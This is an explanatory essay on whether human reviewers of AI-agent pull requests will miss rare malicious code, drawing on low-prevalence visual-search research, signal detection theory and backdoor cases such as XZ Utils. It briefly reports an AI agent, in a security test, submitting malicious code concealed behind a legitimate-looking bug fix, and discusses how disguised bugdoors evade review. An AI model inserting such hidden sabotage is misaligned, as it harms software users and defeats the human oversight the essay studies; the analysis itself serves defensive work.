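# Will Reviewers Miss Rare Malicious Code Among Many Harmless AI Contributions?

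## What do prevalence, misses and code review mean here?

The low-prevalence effect is a finding from the psychology of search that people miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. Most of the evidence comes from studies that asked volunteers, radiologists and airport screeners to find tools, cancers or weapons in cluttered images. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that researchers study searches in which only one or two images in a hundred hold a target because airports and hospitals ask people to do such searches.

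Software teams now do a similar kind of search. AI systems write a growing number of the changes to computer programs, people check many of those changes before they take effect, and a very few may be malicious. If the finding holds for code, reviewers will miss a larger share of the malicious changes because nearly everything else they read is harmless. It may not hold, since reading a program is different from scanning a picture.

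### Pull requests and the agents that write them

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also records past versions. Developers seldom edit the main version directly. They work on a branch, which is a separate copy, and save their work there in steps called commits. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's changes to the main version. According to *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, a pull request's page there contains the author's description, the discussion, the results of automated tests and scans, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Reviewers read the diff, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. Once the required reviews and checks are complete, someone merges the pull request, and the change becomes part of the program.

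Catching saboteurs is a small part of what code review is for. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists sharing knowledge, bringing in newcomers, keeping a team aware of its own code and governance alongside finding defects. It also notes that earlier research repeatedly describes review as demanding work limited by attention. A reviewer usually wants to know whether the change works, whether it fits the rest of the program and whether the next person will understand it. On most days, the reviewer probably doesn't consider that the author might be malicious.

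An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes a task in ordinary words and carries it out over many steps. Copilot cloud agent is a typical example. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can fix bugs, add features, extend tests, update documentation and resolve conflicts between branches. It works in its own temporary environment, where it can run the project's tests, and opens one pull request for each task. The reviewer therefore sees something much like a colleague's contribution. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, these pull requests deserve the same thorough review as any other contribution. As an extra safeguard, in repositories that require approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count towards the required number.

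Actual review is often less strict than that. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests; the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. The share of merged agent-authored pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human work. The psychology of search doesn't apply to these unreviewed changes, because a reviewer can only overlook a malicious line in a diff they have opened.

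Coding agents submit a large number of pull requests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) draws on AIDev, a collection of 932,791 of them. Its compilers identified the pull requests by the agents' bot accounts, labels that the agent platforms attach, and traces in the commit records. This method leaves out code that an agent wrote but a developer submitted by hand without any of these signs, so the collection gives a minimum count.

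### Malicious changes and accidental vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Most vulnerabilities are accidents, such as when a programmer forgets to check the length of an input. A malicious change is code that its author meant to cause harm. One important kind is the code-level backdoor, which *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes as a hidden function that gives elevated privileges or unauthorised access to anyone who knows the secret trigger. In tampered copies of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, the trigger was the username ":)", which gave anyone who typed it full remote control of the machine.

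A reviewer who read that code with any care would presumably object to it. Other malicious changes are much harder to recognise because they imitate mistakes. GitHub's *The 2020 State of the Octoverse* (2020) uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised as a conveniently exploitable bug, and says that a good one can be indistinguishable from an ordinary programming error. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025), an account of a meeting on software security with government participants, gives the attacker's reasoning: programs written in C and C++ already contain so many memory errors that one more will not stand out.

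A reviewer may have little evidence of what a change is meant to do. In 2021, a contributor with the username JiaT75 proposed a change to libarchive, a widely used library, that replaced the function safe_fprintf with the less secure fprintf. The project approved and merged it. The change looked suspicious only after the same contributor was linked to the attack that put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, in 2024. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), written with that hindsight, still leaves open whether the libarchive change was related to the attack.

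The ten security practitioners who met for *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) described the same difficulty in general terms. They found it very hard to infer intent from a single commit and wanted to see the contributor's history as well. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) raises a worse possibility, that a commit may be harmless by itself and become malicious only in combination with others. An AI agent has also submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, during a security test that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026). A human maintainer refused the code. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that it was concealed behind a legitimate-looking bug fix.

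Malicious changes should be much rarer than accidental flaws, because any change a programmer makes can contain a mistake, while sabotage needs an author with a harmful aim and a way into the project. The published counts only partly support this. GitHub reported in 2020 that 17% of a random sample of 521 security advisories concerned explicitly malicious behaviour, but that malicious code accounted for just 0.2% of the alerts sent to developers. For 2025, GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* lists 4,101 reviewed advisories about vulnerabilities and 7,197 about malware. The malware advisories are more numerous, but they concern packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, where an attacker can publish without anyone approving a pull request.

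All of these numbers count only what somebody discovered, and none of them is the share of pull requests that are malicious. Kokkonis and colleagues call backdoor injections in open-source projects "relatively uncommon", though persistent. Participants at the 2024 government meeting thought there were almost certainly countless undetected attacks like the one on XZ. Any such backdoor is still recorded as a harmless change. It is therefore fair to call malicious contributions "rare", but nobody can work out the exact rate from the data.

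### The four outcomes of a review

Psychologists call the thing an inspector is looking for the target. Here the target is a malicious change. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target. In North American breast cancer screening, Wolfe puts it at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose that among 1,000 pull requests exactly one is malicious, a prevalence of 0.1%. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 80% of malicious changes and wrongly reports 1% of harmless ones. Both percentages are invented for the illustration. Averaged over many such batches, the results would be these:

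| | Reviewer reports it as malicious | Reviewer passes it as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious change (1)** | Hit: 0.8 | Miss: 0.2 |
| **Harmless change (999)** | False alarm: about 10 | Correct rejection: about 989 |

A hit is a target that the reviewer reports, a miss is a target that the reviewer passes as harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless item that the reviewer reports as a target. The standard name for passing a harmless item is "correct rejection", which is confusing in code review because it means the reviewer approved the change. A comment counts as a report only if the reviewer suspects harm, so asking the author to rename a variable does not count. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of malicious changes, here 0.2 out of 1, or 20%. The calculation leaves out the 999 harmless changes.

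The rarity of malicious changes causes two problems in this table, even without any psychological effect on the reviewer. Ten of the roughly eleven changes that the reviewer reports are harmless. And someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a useless measure of a reviewer. The software company Datadog faced this problem when it built an AI system to look for malicious pull requests among the nearly 10,000 it handles every week. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues explain in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that they scored the system by balanced accuracy because benign pull requests so outnumber malicious ones. Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate with the share of harmless changes correctly passed, so approving everything scores 50%.

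### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can miss a malicious change for two quite different reasons, and signal detection theory, the standard theory of such yes-or-no decisions, separates them. Imagine that every pull request leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Harmless changes mostly leave little, though a few look odd. Malicious changes mostly leave more, though a well-disguised one may leave hardly any. Plotted on one scale from innocent (left) to suspicious (right), the two groups form two humps that overlap:

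```
harmless changes   ▁▂▃▅▇█▇▅▃▂▁
malicious changes        ▁▂▃▅▇█▇▅▃▂▁
                            |
                 approve <--|--> report
                        criterion
```

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the humps, measured in units of their spread. If the humps coincided, the reviewer could do no better than guess. If they stood far apart, mistakes would almost disappear. A bugdoor works by dragging the lower hump to the left, into the region where harmless changes lie. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, as Wolfe warns, so the word changes its meaning between the two literatures.)

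The vertical line shows the criterion, written c, which is the amount of evidence the reviewer demands before reporting a change. Misses are the part of the malicious hump to the left of the line, and false alarms are the part of the harmless hump to its right. Moving the line to the right gives fewer false alarms and more misses, without changing the reviewer's ability to tell the two groups apart. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the criterion as flexible, with observers adjusting it to the payoffs of being right and wrong. A reviewer whose false alarms annoy colleagues therefore has a reason to move it to the right.

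A miss rate alone is hard to interpret. A reviewer who misses 40% of malicious changes may be unable to recognise them, or may feel uneasy about most of them and approve them anyway. Training in attack techniques might help reviewers who can't recognise malicious changes, but it would help much less if they are reluctant to reject them.

### A higher miss rate, and what it is not

The low-prevalence effect is a rise in the miss rate when targets are rare, which is different from a change in the number of misses. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of malicious changes, however rare they are. If 500 of 1,000 pull requests are malicious, the reviewer misses 100 of them. If one in 1,000 is malicious, the reviewer misses 0.2 on average. The number of misses falls because there are fewer malicious pull requests, but the miss rate is 20% in both cases, so this reviewer shows no low-prevalence effect.

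The low-prevalence effect is a rise in the miss rate itself. The same reviewer becomes less likely to catch the same malicious change because the surrounding changes are harmless. A miss rate of 20% might become 30% or 40%. Wolfe reports that it more than doubled among radiologists reading mammograms. A test can therefore overstate how well reviewers will do in their daily work. If a company tested its reviewers on a batch in which half the changes were malicious, and they caught 80% of those, it could not count on them to catch 80% in the daily queue, where malicious changes are rare.

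The low-prevalence effect is also different from fatigue. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as time on a task goes on, as when a guard watches a screen all night. *Beyond detection rate* analyses it in the same terms of hits, false alarms and criterion. Researchers look for a vigilance decrement by comparing the start of a session with its end while prevalence stays fixed, and for a low-prevalence effect by comparing equally fresh people who face different prevalences. Rest breaks are an obvious remedy for the decrement, but they don't make malicious changes any less rare.

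Older research on vigilance also suggested that people find rare signals less often. But in those experiments, as Wolfe points out, the signal was brief, and an observer whose attention lapsed could not go back to it. A medical image stays in view until the reader chooses to move on, and so does a diff, which makes image screening the closer comparison for code review. A tired reviewer near the end of a long queue of harmless pull requests could still be affected by both lapsing attention and the rarity of malicious code.

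### The argument in four premises

The prediction that rare malicious code will slip past human reviewers, and do so at a higher rate because it is rare, depends on four claims:

1. In inspection tasks, rarity raises the miss rate.
2. Code review is enough like those tasks for the same thing to happen.
3. Malicious changes are rare among agent-authored pull requests.
4. Nothing else in the process catches what the reviewer misses.

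The claim about inspection rests on direct measurement, including measurements of professionals at work, though they were inspecting images. The similarity of code review to inspection is an inference. The two are alike in that a reviewer goes through a long series of mostly harmless items and decides alone when to stop looking. They differ in that a reviewer reads for meaning, has several aims besides security, can question the author, and, unlike someone looking for tumours, may face an adversary who designed the target to look dull.

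The evidence that malicious changes are rare is reasonable but indirect. Lamb and colleagues found no existing collection of malicious pull requests and had to assemble their own from real and simulated attacks. Even if malicious changes are rare among human contributors, they may not be rare among agents, because a single faulty or compromised model could write changes for thousands of projects.

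The claim that other checks let enough of these changes through for a reviewer's miss to matter is easier to defend than the claim that nothing else catches them. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that the automated checks projects ordinarily run cannot detect backdoors such as hard-coded passwords, and that luck and manual review stopped the known attempts. But the XZ backdoor came to light through odd performance after it had got into the code, and Datadog already runs an AI reviewer over its pull requests. If even the weaker claim is false, reviewers may still miss rare malicious changes at a higher rate, but few of those changes will reach the software's users.

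## How much more often do people miss rare targets?

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures with overlapping, ambiguous shapes, like those in a luggage X-ray. The volunteers could study each picture for as long as they liked. Their miss rate was 7% when half of the pictures contained a tool, and roughly four times as high, at 30%, when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's later review puts the lower frequency at 2% rather than 1%, and adds that false alarms fell as misses rose.

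### Volunteers in the laboratory

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff compared those results with their own experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Their volunteers saw between 3 and 18 blurred grey photographs at a time and had to say whether any showed a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Each person searched 200 displays where half contained a tool, 200 where 10% did, and 1,000 where 2% did. The researchers told the volunteers before each set how common tools would be, and also warned them not to slip into answering "no" automatically.

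The warning didn't prevent the effect. These are the results for the ten volunteers who had no way to change an answer:

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Fleck and Mitroff reported the misses and false alarms. The last two columns follow from those averages by the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard deviations:

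d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity hardly changes, which means the volunteers could tell tools from other objects about as well as before. The criterion more than doubles, which means they needed more evidence before saying that they had seen a tool. These values are approximate because the ten volunteers made only four to seven false alarms in total in each condition.

Ten other volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Before corrections, they missed 8%, 19% and 27% of tools as tools became rarer. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Many of the misses therefore came from people who had noticed the tool but answered "no" too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might not be a general cause of high miss rates. Van Wert,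 Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves.

The dispute matters for code review because reviewers spend far longer reading a diff than the three seconds or less these volunteers spent on a display. If the effect came only from hasty key presses, we could infer little from it about careful reviewers.

In further experiments with very simple shapes, rarity increased misses in two kinds of search. In one, the target differed from the other items only in how its parts were arranged, so people had to examine the items closely. In the other, the target stood out almost at once. Forcing people to wait before answering removed the effect only when the target stood out. The delay didn't help in the harder search, where people seemed to miss targets because they stopped looking too soon. Code review is closer to the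 harder search, since a malicious line seldom stands out.

The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of displays or fewer.

### Items that appear less than once in 600 bags

Laboratory volunteers can't view enough images to see many targets that appear once in a thousand. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, therefore used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game supplied about 200 million trials and had 78 kinds of forbidden item, from water bottles to dynamite. Players missed 8% of the items that appeared more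 than 1% of the time, but 73% of the 30 kinds of item that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Mitroff and Biggs found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection (adjusted R² = 0.92). In a logarithmic relation, every tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points, so going from 1% to 0.1% lowers it as much as going from 10% to 1%. The curve shows no point at which detection levels off before reaching zero.

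This is the most alarming result in the literature, but it concerns how often one kind of item appears, such as a particular weapon, rather than prevalence, the share of bags with anything forbidden in them. A player may find contraband regularly and still overlook a kind they have met only once. The researchers also used the frequencies already in the game, so the rare items may have been less familiar to players or harder to see. The 73% is therefore a poor guide to how many malicious changes a reviewer would miss overall. It is more relevant to a reviewer who often catches one sort of problem, such as a password left in the code, and then meets a backdoor of a type they have never seen.

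### Radiologists and screeners

Prevalence may also affect how readily radiologists report disease, although they seemed likely to be an exception. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, so they are unlikely to press a key too hastily. In 2003, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory. But they measured accuracy by the area under a curve that summarises how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases across every possible criterion, and that area can stay the same even when a reader becomes much more reluctant to report disease. When the group reanalysed its data in 2008, the radiologists' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, in a way consistent with a shift in criterion.

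Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied this question in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary screening workload. They added them slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each planted case went to one radiologist. The fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, in which half of the cases showed cancer.

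The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in their clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory session. The difference remained when the researchers removed every case that a reader had already seen in the clinic. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Most of the seven that every reader found had high difficulty ratings.

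The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% against 27%, though this difference was not statistically significant. By the formulas above, the miss and false-alarm rates give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the session, so the radiologists demanded more evidence when cancer was rare. They also give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, which would mean the radiologists were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic. With only 100 cases, that difference in d' could easily be chance, but the study is less clear evidence than the tool experiment that only the criterion shifted.

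The study's main weakness is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, a radiologist may hesitate to report a possible cancer because a healthy woman could be called back for more tests. In the laboratory, the answers had no consequences. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. They also explain that a cleaner test is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their daily cases had cancer, and no one could ask them to read thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory. Their answer about motivation is reasonable, but it doesn't address hesitation over false alarms, so rarity may account for only part of the 18-point gap. The same doubt applies to Wolfe's suggestion that low prevalence might cause perhaps half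 of the errors in screening.

Other professionals show a similar pattern. In 2013, Wolfe and three colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners missed threats more often when threats were rare. Specialists who read cervical smears also missed abnormal cells more often when such cells were rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when fakes were rare.

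Baggage screeners' miss rate is often quoted as being as high as 95%, but without knowing how often the same screeners miss common targets, we can't tell how much of that is due to rarity.

### The pooled evidence

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest meta-analysis of this research so far, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%), and had enough data to calculate both the criterion and d'. The 29 publications don't include the mammogram study or the phone game, so those two add to the pooled evidence.

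The experiments used very different tasks, so the meta-analysis puts their results on a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the number of standard deviations between two averages, with a small correction for studies with few participants. The standard deviation is the typical spread between individuals. Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g means that the measure was higher when targets were rare.

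| | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion** | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The shift in criterion is very large, with a g of −1.80. If individuals' criteria follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, the average person facing rare targets is more reluctant to report one than about 96% of people facing common targets. This g can't be converted into a fixed rise in misses, because the same shift adds few misses when targets are obvious and many when they are subtle. As a rough guide, Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% or 40%.

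The confidence interval shows how precise the estimate of the average effect is. The prediction interval shows where a new study's result would probably fall, and it is wider because results vary between studies. For the criterion, the prediction interval is entirely below zero, but its upper end is so close to zero that some future studies could find almost no shift. For sensitivity, it extends well to both sides of zero, so a particular task may make people better or worse at recognising rare targets, but there is no consistent tendency in either direction.

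Caruso and colleagues then examined which features of the experiments changed the size of the shift. They found no detectable difference between novices and professionals, between kinds of image, or between tasks with and without a time limit. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and when the gap between the two prevalences was wider. The similar results for novices and professionals don't prove that experience gives no protection, since a comparison of this kind can easily fail to detect a moderate benefit, but they agree with the direct studies of radiologists and screeners.

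Horowitz reached a similar conclusion in an earlier meta-analysis, published in 2017, of 37 effects from 13 publications. He found a robust rise in misses that came from a shift in the criterion, not from a change in sensitivity, and no reliable influence of expertise. Unlike Caruso and colleagues, he found that the shift was smaller for simulated baggage and larger for simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues attribute this disagreement partly to method, because Horowitz often drew several effects from the same publication and didn't describe any correction for this. They also couldn't get data from all of his studies and had too few results on shapes for a reliable test. The two analyses share some publications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

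The estimate of −1.80 may overstate the shift. In the newer analysis, the smaller and less precise studies reported the most extreme shifts, and a statistical test confirmed the pattern. This can happen when journals publish small studies only if the results are striking, or when small studies use different tasks from large ones, which is the explanation Caruso and colleagues favour. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, because the other publications hadn't reported enough data. However, when a study tested the same people at both prevalences without reporting how their scores were related, they deliberately used a calculation that understated the effect. The true average shift is probably somewhat smaller than 1.80, but the missing studies would have to be both numerous and very different to reduce it to zero.

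### Below one in a hundred

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of items. Caruso and colleagues set a lower limit of 1%, and they note that few studies of rare targets have gone below it. Malicious code is almost certainly rarer than that. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so about 100 would be malicious every week if the prevalence were 1%. If it received one malicious pull request a year, the prevalence would be about 0.0002%, some 5,000 times lower. Some targets in airport screening are similarly rare. Security staff in the United States have reported about one gun for every 116,000 screenings.

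Existing results conflict on how often people miss targets much rarer than 2%. In the meta-analysis, the shift in criterion grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences. If that linear trend holds, going from 2% to almost zero adds only about 0.1 to the shift. Nearly all of the increase in misses would already have happened at 2%, and laboratory miss rates of 30% or 40% would be a fair guide to rarer targets. The logarithmic curve from the phone game suggests much higher miss rates, because going from 2% to 0.0002% involves four more tenfold drops.

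Neither pattern can be trusted much when extrapolated that far. Caruso and colleagues fitted their line to comparisons whose prevalences differed by 25 to 48 percentage points, and no prevalence was below 1%. The curve from the game describes particular kinds of item in searches that may often have contained another target. It must also flatten eventually, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

There is another reason to expect the effect to level off. Someone who reviews 2,000 changes a year will probably see no malicious ones, whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a million. If people adjust to the rarity they experience, those two rates should affect them equally. Testing this would be hard, because showing a reviewer even 20 malicious changes at a rate of one in 10,000 would take 200,000 pull requests, or a century of that reviewer's work.

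## Why do people miss rare targets more often?

A gun in a suitcase looks the same however rare guns are, so rarity must affect the person looking. Psychologists have proposed that when targets are rare, people may demand more evidence before reporting one, stop searching sooner, pay less attention to the features that would help them find it, or answer "no" out of habit. More than one of these can happen at once, and they would call for different remedies in code review.

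### A stricter criterion

Suppose an inspector wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. The best criterion then depends on how common targets are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Signal detection theory combines these in one number, β:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the prevalence. The inspector should report an item when the suspicion it arouses is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless item. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, with the same spread, the best criterion is

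c = ln(β) / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm and c is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves. The miss rate is then

miss rate = Φ(c − d'/2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. These are the results for an inspector with a d' of 2.5, an illustrative figure for someone who is good but not perfect:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | β | Best criterion (c) | Targets missed | False alarms |
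|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 99 | 1.84 | 72.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 false alarms | 0.99 | 0.00 | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 false alarms | 9.99 | 0.92 | 37.1% | 1.5% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% raises the best possible inspector's miss rate from about 11% to 72%. The extra misses come from a stricter criterion that greatly reduces total mistakes, even though they look like negligence. Among 10,000 items with 100 targets, an inspector who left the criterion at zero would make about 11 misses and 1,046 false alarms. The stricter criterion gives about 72 misses and 10 false alarms.

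It is unrealistic to treat a missed backdoor and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad, this offsets the rarity at a prevalence of 1%, and a reviewer who balances the two errors optimally again misses about 11% of backdoors. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same reviewer misses 37%. A good disguise makes backdoors harder to tell from harmless code, which lowers d'. If d' were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the miss rate at 0.1% prevalence would rise from 37% to 78%.

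Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to find a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied both how often it appeared and the rewards and penalties for hits and misses. People found a smaller share of the targets when targets were rarer. They also came close to earning as much as possible, after the researchers allowed for people not valuing rewards in proportion to their size.

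The volunteers who searched for tools among toys and fruit did less well. Fleck and Mitroff had told them to treat the task like airport security, where it was imperative to miss nothing dangerous. Even if misses had been no worse than false alarms, their best criteria under the formula would have been 0, 0.6 and just over 1 as tools became rarer. Their actual criteria were about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. They shifted by about the right amount, but at every prevalence they were too reluctant to report a tool.

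### When missing is not rational

It is rational to accept some misses to avoid false alarms, and a team that wants fewer misses from equally skilled reviewers has to accept more false alarms. But the balance a reviewer strikes depends on which harms the reviewer counts. Holding up a harmless change annoys a colleague today, while the harm from a backdoor falls mostly on strangers, perhaps years later. The reviewer's criterion for raising an alarm can therefore demand much more evidence than is good for the people who use the software.

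If a company like Datadog received one malicious change a year, roughly one change in 500,000 would be malicious. Keeping the miss rate at 11% would then make sense only if a miss cost about 500,000 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes $100 of an engineer's time, the backdoor would have to cost $50 million, which is not absurd. But reviewers would have to question about a tenth of all harmless changes, or around 1,000 a week, and few teams would put up with that.

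A reviewer can also go wrong by using the wrong prevalence. The p in the formula should reflect everything the reviewer knows about a change. If an unfamiliar contributor edits the code that checks passwords, the chance of malice may be many times the average for the whole queue, so the reviewer should need less evidence than usual to flag the change. A reviewer who uses the average for every change will miss too many attacks where they are most likely.

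People may also respond to frequency more than their own interests justify. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), volunteers looked for some targets that were common and others that carried a higher reward. Unequal rewards helped them find the rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two favoured different targets. This fits poorly with the idea that people simply maximise what they earn. Higher stakes probably reduce the low-prevalence effect without removing it.

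### Stopping the search sooner

The criterion matters only once a person has looked at the target, and often they never do. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that rarity separately changes two things: how much evidence people demand from each object they examine, and how long they search before declaring that there is no target (the quitting threshold).

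To test this, they gradually varied the prevalence over a long series of searches. The criterion and the time people took to answer "no" followed the prevalence, but sensitivity and the time people took to report a target did not. A change in one overall criterion wouldn't explain why people gave up faster when targets were rare.

Giving up faster can't be the whole explanation either. Someone who examines fewer objects has fewer chances to find a tool or to mistake something else for one, so hits and false alarms should fall in roughly the same proportion. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, hits fell by about a quarter between the highest and lowest prevalence, but false alarms fell by more than nine-tenths. The volunteers must also have become more reluctant to call something a tool.

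Eye-tracking gives a more direct measure because it shows whether people looked at the targets they missed. In an experiment by Peltier and Becker with a prevalence of 10%, people never looked at the target in 76% of misses. In the rest, they looked at it but didn't report it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, also reports that people look at fewer objects per image as prevalence falls.

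People seem to learn when to stop from how long their successful searches take. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (2022) tracked volunteers' eyes and secretly added a target to the display partway through a search. When targets appeared after about two seconds instead of four, people examined fewer items before they answered "no". They gave up more than three seconds sooner, or 25% faster, than people who searched without this manipulation.

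If code reviewers learn in the same way, how quickly they usually find bugs will determine how long they read. A reviewer who tends to spot problems within a few minutes may approve a change soon after that if they have found nothing. They would then miss a backdoor that takes an hour to work out, even if they would have recognised it given more time. However, nobody in these studies read code, and a team's rules or an interesting problem might keep a reviewer reading for longer.

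### Weaker search guidance

When people search a scene, they look first at objects that stand out or that share features with the target. Psychologists call this search guidance. If guidance weakens when a target is rare, people can miss the target even after a long search, because they spend the time looking at other things.

In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this with searches that volunteers could not end early. Some volunteers watched letter-like shapes drift across a screen, 24 at a time, for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, either a T or an L. Others searched still displays that stayed up for six seconds whatever they pressed. The researchers divided the moving display into six-second periods for analysis. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of these periods,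 and the same two rates were used for the still displays.

If early quitting caused the effect, it should have been much smaller with moving shapes, but Becker and colleagues detected no difference in its size between the two kinds of display. Across both, people found 48.4% of targets at the higher prevalence and 43.5% at the lower one. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, had also found the effect when images appeared one after another at a fixed pace, so again people could not stop early.

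In a second experiment, volunteers looked for both letters at once. One letter appeared in 40% of all displays and the other in 10%, while the other half had no target. People found the common letter in 41.4% of the displays that contained it and the rare letter in 36.8%. Early quitting doesn't easily explain this gap, because people who give up on a display don't know which letter they have failed to find.

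Becker and colleagues conclude that people examine an object only if it reaches a certain level of activation, which combines how much it stands out and how closely it resembles an expected target. Rare targets reach that level less often. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter criterion could produce the same results, but they doubt that it explains everything because of the earlier finding that people never looked at most of the targets they missed. That finding came from still displays, so the evidence for guidance in moving displays is indirect. The effect was also only about five percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether it was the same size in both kinds of display. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds some support, with eye-tracking evidence that planted targets work by changing guidance.

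Code review is more like the search for two letters, because reviewers find ordinary bugs all the time. Finding those bugs might keep them reading for longer than if they never found anything. But they would also learn to look where bugs usually are, and an attacker can put a backdoor somewhere else.

### Answering "no" out of habit

After hundreds of harmless items, a person may press "no" before they have taken in what they saw. Fleck and Mitroff used this to explain why the tendency to miss rare targets more often largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Of the corrections, 94.4% changed a miss into a hit.

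The volunteers who couldn't correct themselves also seemed to notice some of their mistakes. They slowed down by 161 milliseconds after missing a rare tool, although the screen didn't show that they had been wrong. They had answered 231 milliseconds faster in the searches before a miss than in those before a hit.

In Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe's 2009 experiments, volunteers still missed rare targets more often even though they could correct their answers, probably because the images were more like real baggage than Fleck and Mitroff's. Fleck and Mitroff showed separate objects on a white background, so a volunteer could recognise a hammer a moment after pressing the wrong key. In an X-ray of a packed bag, objects overlap, and someone who never made out the knife would not know there was a mistake to correct.

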